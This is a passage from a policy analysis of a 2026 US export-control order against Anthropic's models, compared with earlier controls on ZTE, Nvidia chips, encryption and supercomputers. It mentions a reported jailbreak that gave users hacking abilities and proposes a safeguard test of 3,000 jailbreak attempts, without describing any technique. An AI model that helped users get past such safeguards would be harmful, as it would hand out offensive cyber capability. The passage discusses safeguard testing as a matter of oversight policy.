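Conditions for lifting a control can serve very different purposes. A condition to repair a flaw ends once the company has repaired it. Anthropic repaired the reported flaw with its new classifier, but the repair is not one of the three undertakings. BIS presumably took it into account when it re-evaluated the risk.

Anthropic's undertakings concern ongoing conduct, so it can never finish carrying them out. That makes sense for a model that people keep attacking in new ways, but it also means the dispute over one jailbreak has no natural end.

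The June 26 annex limited who had access. Limits like this make sense before a repair is finished, because defenders can keep working while the public waits. The danger is that the limit outlasts the repair and officials end up choosing a company's customers.

Neither letter set a time limit. The original order ran "until further notice", and the undertakings have no reported end date. If the order had expired after 30 days, the department would have had to restate its reasons or let the control lapse. A control with a fixed expiry can lapse while the model is still dangerous, but Congress or BIS could solve that by allowing renewal based on new evidence.

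In both letters, Lutnick kept the power to act if circumstances changed. On June 30 he mentioned only changes that would justify a new control. He is not reported to have offered to release a developer from its undertakings if circumstances changed in its favor, for example if several competitors released models with the same abilities.

### A checklist for a complete condition

A company can plan around a condition if it knows what triggers it, how to meet it, and what happens if the condition isn't met. The June letters provide little of this information.

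| Element | What it should settle | June 26 | June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event brings the condition into play | No | Partly: "malicious activity", undefined |
| Measurable test | What result is good enough | No | No |
| Tester | Who measures it | Partly: Commerce judges the risk | Partly: BIS judges the risk |
| Deadline | How long the company has, and when the control ends | No | No |
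| Partial relief | What may continue in the meantime | Yes: Mythos 5 for listed organizations | No steps short of a new license requirement |
| Reimposition | What brings the control back | Partly: a power without criteria | Partly: a power without criteria |
| Appeal | Who can overrule the decision | No | No |

The most serious gap is that no public document gives the result Anthropic had to reach when CAISI tested Fable's safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) quotes Lutnick's explanation on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Another developer could not use that explanation to check its own model.

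A complete condition doesn't have to be long. Here is an invented one for a flaw like Amazon's:

*If CAISI confirms that a jailbreak gives users hacking abilities they could not get from other public models, the developer has 14 days to block it. CAISI then makes 3,000 varied attempts that the developer has not seen, and the developer passes if none succeeds. Verified security teams keep access throughout. If the developer fails, a license requirement applies to everyone else for 30 days, which Commerce can renew only on new test results. The developer can appeal to a panel that must rule within a week.*

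Each number is debatable. Three thousand failed attempts show a success rate below about 0.1% only for the kinds of attack that CAISI tries, and 14 days is too long if criminals are already using the flaw. But both sides could debate the numbers before an emergency instead of during one.

### The June 2 executive order

Officials were already working on a general process when the dispute began. Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to designate "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to show such models to the government for up to 30 days.

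The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government. People often describe this period as a wait before public release. A developer that handed over a model on September 1 might give it to those partners on October 1, and the order sets no limit on how long the public waits after that. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the cut because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

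Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critics say the June 12 letter contradicted that sentence, and politically it did. Legally, though, the sentence only stops officials from citing that section as authority to require licenses. A later clause preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws, such as ECRA. A developer also could not enforce the sentence in court, because the order creates no rights against the government.

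### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI received a request from the government rather than an order. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the ...". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Semafor and Bloomberg both described the partners as approved by the government. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, which does not necessarily mean it sought approval.

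Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as calling the limit a "short-term step" toward wider release, but OpenAI also said that government reviews like this were not sustainable. The restriction ended after 12 days. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI.

This request kept GPT-5.6 Sol from most Americans as well as from foreigners, which an export control could not have done directly.

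### What officials have published since

The White House said in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Companies then agreed to the framework at a White House meeting, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish it. Much of the industry therefore doesn't know which models it covers, where the thresholds are, or who the trusted partners are. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on October 13, and that it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

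Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended, and there seems to be no public record of when they got the model back. If they had to keep waiting, it was because of an informal understanding and not a license requirement.

As of early December 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security does not appear to have published any rule on when the use of a hosted model needs a license. The November rule covers the agency's concerns about remote use of chips and servers.

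### A way back to market, or licensing without rules

One argument for the June terms is that they worked quickly. Officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it had addressed their concerns, and the restrictions ended 18 days after they began. Four days before they ended, Lutnick had cleared vetted defenders to use Mythos 5. The undertakings were also mild, and nobody had a tested standard for jailbreaks that Lutnick could have written into a letter. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) concludes from this that companies in Anthropic's position may do better by cooperating than by suing.

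Critics reply that the terms look mild only because the threat behind them is severe. Two weeks after Fable's removal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as a preapproval system in which "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. The liberal Center for American Progress reached a similar view from the other side of politics. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to officials exercising discretion in secret. It imagines an administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not to its Democratic counterpart, with no way for outsiders to find out.

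OpenAI's case is the best evidence that the voluntary process has become compulsory in practice, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and its executives probably considered it. However, the company was already working with the government and might have agreed to a short delay anyway. The clearest test would be a developer refusing a request and releasing its model, but none is publicly known to have done so since June.

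The vagueness also creates a bad incentive. Anthropic promised to report malicious activity, but Commerce can reimpose the controls if circumstances change, and a report of a serious attack could count as such a change. This gives a company reason to investigate slowly and describe its findings cautiously, which is the opposite of what officials want. Officials could fix this by promising not to reimpose a control over a flaw that the company reports promptly and repairs by a set date.

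Anthropic is also poorly placed to resist further demands. It had recently filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of $965 billion, and Bove points out that investors would have to consider the risk of another shutdown. That risk can affect a negotiation even if officials make no threats.

The June letters were therefore a reasonable way to end one emergency, and the partial return of Mythos 5 is worth copying. But the letters are a poor model for the next case, because another developer could read both and still not know what to do.

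### Proposals for a statute

Amodei called for government power over dangerous models two days before Lutnick used such a power against Anthropic. His June 10 essay called for mandatory testing by a "qualified third party" in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving the government legal authority to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, with fines tied to a company's global revenue that rise with repeated violations. It also proposes protections against government overreach.

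Officials could fairly say that Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to stop dangerous models and then objected when it stopped one. Anthropic correctly answers that it had asked for outside tests and rules that apply equally to every leading developer, and that the June order had neither. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in mandatory testing, because a company of its size can afford it more easily than a startup can.

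The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on July 23. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains how the bill's emergency orders would work. A developer that received one could demand an expedited hearing, at which the responsible cabinet secretary would have to justify it. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington, and from there to the appeals court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

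This would supply much of what the June letters lacked, most importantly a way to appeal. The fines are modest for a company like Anthropic. One violation lasting 18 days would cost it at most $180 million, or about 0.02% of its valuation. This shows why Anthropic's proposal ties fines to revenue.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of "imminent-catastrophic-risk". That might not have stopped Lutnick, who cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could do the same and argue that the bill's procedures don't apply. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. Its proposal would close this gap by applying those protections whatever legal authority the government uses.

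Congress has not acted on either idea. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, and the bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

### The case against any such power

Some critics oppose any licensing process, even an improved one. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout praises the June 2 order for rejecting mandatory licensing but warns that even voluntary review could become gatekeeping that favors established companies, slows innovation and gives future administrations too much leverage over developers. The framework's early history supports his worry about established companies, since three of the largest developers saw a draft that smaller ones did not know how to get.

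A government that can approve models can also demand changes to them. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly make release depend on what a model is allowed to say about politics. Courts could stop that if they learned of it, but a developer waiting for approval has little reason to sue.

The alternative is to punish people who misuse models. In his order of June 2, Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Prosecution leaves honest users alone and doesn't require officials to predict what a model will do. But it works badly against a foreign intelligence service, whose officers will probably never appear in an American court, and it comes too late when an attack does harm that can't be undone.

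The government restricted Fable without a statutory power to do so, and no court has ordered it to stop. If Congress passes nothing, officials can still restrict models through is-informed letters, without a hearing or a published test. Opponents of a statutory power who want the government to have no control over the release of hosted models would therefore need a statute too, one that says export law does not cover those models.

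## How orders against ZTE and Nvidia were eased

Before it wrote to Anthropic, the Commerce Department had restricted individual companies and then eased the restrictions subject to conditions. In 2018 it cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American suppliers for 89 days. In 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision within months. ZTE's conditions fill 25 pages, while the only widely reported condition for the H20 was that Nvidia pay the US government a percentage of the revenue.

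### What ZTE did

From 2010, ZTE used front companies to ship American electronics to Iran, in violation of the US embargo. While under investigation, ZTE formed a team of employees to destroy records of the shipments. Each member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of about $150,000 for breaking it.

ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017, admitted 380 violations of the export rules and paid $892 million. BIS suspended a further $300 million penalty and a seven-year denial order, which bars a company from any transaction subject to the EAR. Neither would take effect if ZTE broke no more export rules and told BIS the truth.

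ZTE had assured the government in two letters that it had punished or would punish 39 employees involved in the scheme. In February 2018 BIS asked for details, including the employees' pay and bonuses. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the letters of reprimand it had described, and that all but one of the employees had received their 2016 bonuses.

BIS notified ZTE on March 13 that it might activate the ban. The company replied three days later, asking why it would risk its own destruction to avoid sending a few reprimands. BIS called ZTE's reasons "red herrings" in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018), published in the Federal Register. It reasoned that if $892 million in penalties had not made ZTE truthful, another $300 million probably wouldn't either. On April 15 it imposed the full seven-year ban.

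No one could now sell ZTE any item subject to the EAR, or service any it already had. The company depended on American chips and software, and in early May it announced that its major operations had ceased, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). On May 13 President Trump, who was negotiating a trade deal with China, wrote that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast". He did so against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials.

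### The 2018 settlement

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, signed in June, set a penalty of $1.761 billion. ZTE had already paid $361 million of that in 2017. It had to pay $1 billion more within 60 days and put the remaining $400 million in escrow at an American bank, where BIS could claim it if ZTE broke the terms.

ZTE also agreed to:

- replace the entire boards of its two main companies within 30 days
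- dismiss every leader at or above senior vice president, and any other executive responsible for the misconduct
- pay for a compliance coordinator, chosen by BIS, and a staff of at least six for ten years
- submit nine audits
- let US officials check in China how it used American goods, without the limits that an understanding between the two governments normally placed on such visits

BIS imposed a new ten-year ban on ZTE but suspended it, and could activate it if ZTE broke any condition. ZTE gave up the right to appeal such a decision and kept only the right to notice and a chance to respond.

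ZTE only had to make payments to end the original ban. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018), ZTE had paid the $1 billion and met the escrow requirement, so BIS lifted the ban on July 13. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) did not announce its choice of coordinator, the former federal prosecutor Roscoe Howard, until August, so ZTE could buy American chips again before the public knew who would monitor it. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross relied on the department's remaining controls over ZTE. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, quotes him as listing "three interlocking elements": the suspended ban, the escrow money and the compliance team.

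### What the monitors found

People often confuse ZTE's two monitors. Howard reported to Commerce under the 2018 settlement. A federal court in Texas had appointed the other under the 2017 guilty plea, and the court extended that monitor's term from three years to five after ZTE's false statements became known.

The court's supervision ended in March 2022 with a mixed ruling. In *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (2022), Judge Ed Kinkeade found ZTE responsible for a conspiracy to commit visa fraud. The director of its New Jersey laboratory had recruited Chinese scientists on visas that allowed them to work only at a university in Georgia. ZTE kept making payments to support the scheme into 2019, after it had dismissed its old leaders.

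Kinkeade acknowledged that ZTE had improved a compliance program that had been "effectively nonexistent". He credited the court's monitor with much of that progress, but summed up ZTE's record of compliance as "sometimes". The dismissals had also achieved less than the settlement's wording suggests, because the outgoing executives chose their successors.

The judge did not revoke ZTE's probation, partly because the company had already served the maximum term and paid the maximum fine, so it was unclear what he could do next. Fox Business' *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling* notes that the Commerce settlement still applied. Commerce could therefore still use the suspended ban and the $400 million against ZTE after the court had run out of penalties.

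It is uncertain whether BIS will use these penalties. Freifeld and Lynch (2025) reported in *China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US* that the Justice Department was investigating alleged bribery by ZTE in South America and elsewhere. One source told them that Commerce was reviewing whether the same conduct violated the 2018 agreement. Reactivating the ban could halt ZTE's operations again, and a president has already stepped in once on ZTE's behalf. The escrow lets BIS punish ZTE without shutting it down.

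### How Congress reacted

Many senators thought Trump had let ZTE off. In June 2018 the Senate passed a defense bill with an amendment that would have restored the penalties. *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, from Senator Van Hollen's office, includes the amendment's text, under which "no Federal official may modify any penalty" of this sort. The vote was 85 to 10, according to Good Morning America's *Senate votes overwhelmingly to reverse White House deal with Chinese telecom ZTE*, but it was on the whole defense bill, so it overstates support for the amendment.

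The House version had no such provision. *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018) reports that the White House lobbied heavily and successfully to keep it out of the final text. The Senate then passed the weaker bill 87 to 10. According to the South China Morning Post's *Two US lawmakers criticise watered-down Senate bill that allows ZTE to survive*, Marco Rubio, a Republican sponsor of the amendment, voted against the annual defense bill for the first time.

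The same defense act contained ECRA, which gave officials permanent powers over exports and which Lutnick cited against Anthropic eight years later. Congress had removed a provision from the act that would have limited how officials could ease one export penalty.

### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just outside the 2023 chip controls. Its total processing performance was 2,368, slightly under the 2,400 threshold for the controlled category covering less powerful chips. Its performance density, about 2.9, was too low to meet that category's alternative test.

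Those measures don't include memory speed. A chip running a language model has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can answer. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second. If a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes, the chip can read them about 57 times a second, which limits a single user's answer to about 57 tokens a second. Nvidia's H100, which China could not buy, has nearly seven times the processing performance but slower memory, so its limit is about 48. The H20 was therefore good for running large models, though poor for training them.

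On April 9, 2025, the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20, or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds, to China. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer and said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a securities filing six days later. It expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders.

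In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses to sell the H20. Lutnick connected the decision to a trade agreement on Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, and other officials argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. Both are possible reasons to allow the sales, but the chip had not changed and was as useful in a supercomputer as before.

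The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. Trump confirmed the agreement and said he had first asked for 20%. In its next quarterly filing, however, Nvidia wrote that officials had granted some licenses and "expressed an expectation" of 15% or more, but had published no rule requiring it. Nvidia then sold few H20s, after Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying them, so the government can have collected little, if anything.

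### Whether the government can charge for permission

The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The government can charge exporters for services, but in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) the Supreme Court held that such a charge must fairly match the services they use. It struck down a harbor charge on exports because the amount depended on the value of the cargo. A 15% share of revenue has the same weakness, since the payment on a $2 billion order is twice that on a $1 billion order even though the larger order costs BIS no more to review.

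Nvidia could not legally sell the chip without a license, so its agreement to pay shows mainly that it preferred 85% of the revenue to none. This weakens any argument by officials that the payment was voluntary and therefore not a tax.

A second problem is that ECRA prohibits fees for submitting, processing or considering a license application. It is hard to believe that Congress would ban even a small application fee but let officials sell the license itself, though the government might argue that the 15% was the price of approval and not of consideration.

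No court has had to decide. The company best placed to sue was Nvidia, and it wanted the licenses.

Payment is also a poor condition on policy grounds. Requiring a license was justified only if the H20 endangered national security, and Nvidia's payment did not reduce that danger. A revenue share also gives the government a financial interest in higher sales of a product it has called a risk. ZTE paid far more, but as a penalty for violations it had admitted, which the law allows.

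### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then set written conditions for such sales. It covers chips with a total processing performance under 21,000 and memory speeds under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's.

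An exporter that meets the conditions doesn't automatically get a license, only a case-by-case review.

For each product, the total processing performance shipped to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of what American customers have received since it went on sale. If Nvidia had supplied 200,000 H200s in the United States (an invented figure), it could send 100,000 to China. The abandoned Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have let India import half that many comparable chips through 2027. Because the allowance grows with American sales, a chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have almost none.

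An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from every shipment and confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. The testing must take place in the United States. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in the deal, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason.

**Remote users.** The exporter must list the intended remote users in China, Russia and six other countries, along with those whose parent companies are based there. The buyer must screen out military and blacklisted users. Unless BIS agrees, a buyer that rents out computing power can't pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. It also can't give prohibited users remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips.

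**American supply.** The exporter certifies that its sales to China won't delay any American order or use factory capacity needed for American customers.

BIS's restriction on algorithms, written five months before the June order, limited access to hosted models. BIS attached it to the sale of chips, so it did not have to claim that using a model is an export. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power takes the same approach.

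Checking the users is much harder than checking the chips. An American laboratory can measure a chip's speed, but the exporter has to rely on its Chinese customer for the list of remote users. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule doesn't give it inspection rights in China comparable to the special ones ZTE accepted.

The rule also treats Chinese companies inconsistently. A company's data center in Shanghai can qualify for case-by-case review, but its subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, though American officials could probably inspect the Malaysian site more easily.

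The rule contains no payment condition. Instead, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips in the same week, with exemptions for most American uses. Nvidia's manufacturer makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import the chips for testing before it can export them to China, and the government can collect the 25% when they arrive. The Constitution allows import duties, which makes this arrangement harder to challenge than the 15%, although a critic could still call it an export tax collected on import.

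### Comparison with the June order

| | ZTE, 2018 | H20, 2025 | January 2026 rule | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | False statements while on probation | Possible use in a Chinese supercomputer | None: it eased existing chip controls | A reported jailbreak, and the risk of foreign military use |
| Did the terms address it? | Largely, through audits and new leaders | No published term did | Partly, by screening users | The new classifier did; the undertakings are broader |
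| Who verified? | BIS, its coordinator and a court monitor | Nobody, as far as is public | Laboratories for chips, mainly exporters and buyers for users | CAISI tested the safeguards, and BIS judged the risk |
| Duration | 89-day ban, ten years of terms | About four months until licenses, with the requirement still in force | No end date | 18-day control, undertakings with no end date |
| Reimposition | BIS activates the suspended ban after a breach | BIS refuses or revokes licenses | BIS refuses licenses or disqualifies a laboratory | Commerce sends another letter |

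The orders against ZTE and Anthropic both took effect immediately, led to a shutdown, and ended in promises backed by the threat of a new restriction. But ZTE had admitted hundreds of violations and agreed in advance to the punishment for another, while nobody accused Anthropic of breaking export law. It was reasonable to make ZTE replace its directors and pay for its own supervisor, because it had destroyed evidence. A company whose product has a flaw should mainly have to fix the flaw.

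The way BIS wrote and enforced ZTE's terms is still a useful example. ZTE knew what it had to do, who would check, and when its obligations would end. BIS had caught the company's lie by asking for pay records instead of accepting its assurances. By contrast, Anthropic's June 30 undertakings do not provide for an outside auditor.

The H20 case is legally closer to the June order, because in both the government sent a letter to one company and set no public test for lifting the requirement. But the H20 had no defect and stayed within the limits BIS had published. Nvidia could have answered the government's concern only by making a weaker chip, whereas Anthropic could train a classifier and CAISI could test it. The government therefore had a technical reason to change its mind about Fable that it never had for the H20.

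## How controls on encryption, computers and hacking tools were relaxed

ZTE and Nvidia could each bargain over a restriction that applied to one company. A control on a whole technology applies to everyone who makes it, so officials usually loosen it by rewriting a rule or a list, as the United States has done with encryption, fast computers and hacking tools. People often conclude from the encryption case that controls on software always fail. Woodward and Rogoyski draw the usual lesson that export controls work poorly on anything people can copy and share at almost no cost.

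### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department licensed most encryption exports as munitions, because officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence.

Americans could use any encryption they liked in the United States. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, export controls also let the Clinton administration influence what they bought, because most companies didn't want to pay for two versions of the same product.

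The controls depended mainly on key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In July 1998 the digital-rights group EFF found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. At about 90 billion keys a second, the machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds, but trying every 128-bit key would have taken about 10^20 years.

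### Access in return for key recovery

In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), offered companies freer export in return for building key recovery into their products.

A product with key recovery lets officials with legal authority read a user's messages "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". An approved agent typically holds a spare key. A company could export such a product with an encryption key of any length to all but seven countries after a one-time review.

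Few companies had key-recovery products ready, so the rule included a transitional deal. For two years from January 1997, a company could export 56-bit encryption without key recovery if it committed to building or marketing products that had it. The company had to submit a business plan. Its permission lasted six months at a time, and the bureau would renew it only if the company had met the plan's "explicit benchmarks and milestones".

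Anthropic got Fable back on similar terms, by changing the product. The 1996 terms were much better on paper than the June letters, because a company knew what it had to do, who would judge its progress, when the next check was and when the arrangement ended. The policy still failed. In 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the administration retreated from its key recovery requirements and relaxed the controls on 56-bit products generally and on stronger ones for certain customers.

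The main problem was that few customers wanted what the government was asking companies to build. Businesses saw the use of a spare key in case an employee lost one or left, but they wanted to choose who held it and objected to the government having a say. A German bank had even less reason to buy a product designed to let American officials read its messages, especially if a company outside the United States sold one without that feature. Clinton had ruled that encryption controls would apply even where comparable foreign products existed. That settled the legal question of foreign availability, but the bank could still buy the foreign product.

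A store of spare keys also attracts thieves. Anyone who breaks into it can read the messages of every customer whose key is there, so key recovery weakened the privacy that people bought the product for.

The government also gave up most of its leverage before it got anything in return, because companies could export 56-bit products right away and deliver key recovery later. Even after the two years ended, they could keep servicing those products and apply for licenses to sell more to existing customers. Approvals for the strongest products seem to have been rare, too. One law firm, in FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle*, knew of only one company, its own client, with approval for a key as long as 256 bits.

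### Printed books, web pages and the Bernstein case

The 1996 rule exempted printed books of encryption source code but required a license to export the same code on a disk. In 1997 volunteers in Europe used this exemption to rebuild PGP, a popular American encryption program, by scanning thousands of printed pages. The Bureau of Export Administration had anticipated this and reserved the right to control code printed in a form that machines could scan.

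Posting the code online counted as an export unless the publisher took precautions. One approved method was to check that each computer requesting the file was in the United States and to make every user acknowledge the export rules. The bureau did not ask publishers to check users' nationality. Giving the program to a foreigner inside the United States also did not count as an export under the bureau's special definition for encryption software, except at an embassy or another affiliate of a foreign country. A French student in Boston could therefore download a strong encryption program in 1997, whereas the June 2026 order barred such a student from using Fable.

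The bureau said it controlled encryption software because of what the software does on a computer, not because of any ideas it conveys. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had already challenged that distinction. He sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a license to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code is speech, and ruled against the State Department's licensing system in 1996 and the Commerce Department's in 1997.

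In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed with her by two votes to one. It objected to the process as much as to the secrecy, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and no court reviewed their decisions. The full court then decided to rehear the case, so the panel's decision no longer counted as precedent. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on whether the controls were constitutional. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code has some First Amendment protection, but it also did not decide whether the controls were lawful.

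The courts made the encryption controls riskier to defend but did not permanently strike them down. At the same time, companies were complaining about lost sales, and EFF had shown how weak 56-bit keys were. It is hard to say which pressure mattered most.

The administration announced its main relaxation of encryption controls in September 1999 and put it into effect in January 2000, mostly replacing licensing with technical reviews and sales reports. After a review, companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers outside countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. They had to report certain sales afterward and still needed licenses to sell to some foreign governments. Programmers who published source code for free could skip the review if they sent the government a copy or the web address.

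### Computer speed limits

The United States has long restricted exports of fast computers because they help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. During the Cold War it coordinated these controls through CoCom, a group of Western allies in which any member could block another's sale to the Soviet bloc. CoCom closed in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its members, who include Russia, set a common control list by consensus, but each decides for itself which exports to license.

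The American controls used a speed threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 2002 presidents had changed it seven times in about eight years and raised it almost a thousandfold, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor. That is equivalent to doubling the threshold about every ten months.

| Date | License needed for sales to China, Russia or India above |
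|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |
| March 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops, up from 29 |

*The table leaves out several changes.*

Officials mostly justified the increases by foreign availability, meaning that buyers could get comparable machines elsewhere. The evidence was often weak. To justify the January 2002 increase, the White House told Congress that ten named companies would soon make 190,000-MTOPS servers widely available. GAO asked the companies and found that only one, the American firm Unisys, was making them. The prediction came from the computer industry, which had asked for the change. Commerce had not done a formal study because, officials told GAO, the industry had already made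 its case informally.

An earlier report, GAO's *Export Controls*, found in 1998 that subsidiaries of American manufacturers dominated the overseas market. These subsidiaries had to follow American rules, so they were not a real foreign alternative for customers. Two of the three Japanese companies that competed worldwide said they had sold nothing to the group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

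The better argument for raising the limits was that buyers could get around them by linking slower computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had used freely available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. One facility in India, which the Commerce Department had blacklisted over weapons programs, advertised such a system. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective.

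Experts at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis found that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine. The controls could therefore still slow a weapons program, even if they couldn't keep it from reaching a given level of computing power.

### What the computer limits mean for training compute

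Computers below a raised threshold can still have military uses. A 2001 Energy Department report concluded that computers with 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. A year later, exporters could ship machines 19 times as fast to China without a license. The Defense Department did 98% of its military computing on machines at or below the new limit. Officials told GAO that they had based the limit on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on the weapons work such computers could do.

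The measure itself aged as well. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the agency explained that MTOPS treated computers built from cheap processors too much like specialized supercomputers. It also counted calculations on short numbers, which ordinary chips had become good at for handling video and sound, and so overstated some machines' scientific performance by up to a factor of two. The new formula counts only 64-bit calculations and gives each processor a weight:

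adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × trillions of 64-bit calculations a second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which were common in specialized supercomputers, and 0.3 for others. A vector machine therefore reached the 2006 limit of 0.75 at about 0.83 trillion calculations a second, and other machines reached it at 2.5 trillion.

In 2006 BIS stopped counting low-precision calculations because they had little relevance to weapons design. In 2022 it based the AI chip controls on a measure that fully counts 8-bit and 16-bit calculations, because AI training mostly uses them. Neither choice was wrong, since a limit on computing speed depends on a guess about which calculations are dangerous, and regulators have to revise it when the danger changes.

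Thresholds based on training compute have the same weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run takes 5 × 10^25 operations and that this figure quadruples every year. The largest run would pass the 10^26 threshold of the abandoned 2025 rule within six months. After five years it would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, and the threshold would cover models trained with about one five-hundredth as much compute. BIS can then keep the threshold and require licenses for a growing number of ordinary models, or raise it and stop controlling some models that are as dangerous as before.

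Congress tried to make officials face this choice openly. A 1998 law requires the president to report on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security before raising the computer limit. In 2002 GAO found that the White House had seriously addressed only availability. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the justification did not fully meet the law. A similar reporting requirement for AI would need someone outside the agency to check the report before the change took effect.

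Updating limits regularly is still better than waiting for a crisis. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the limit to 70 in *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) because new database servers were about to exceed the old one, and said this would leave room for "a few years' growth". Scheduling a review is a modest step, but neither the 2025 entry for model weights nor the June 2026 order set a date for one.

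### The 2013 controls on hacking tools

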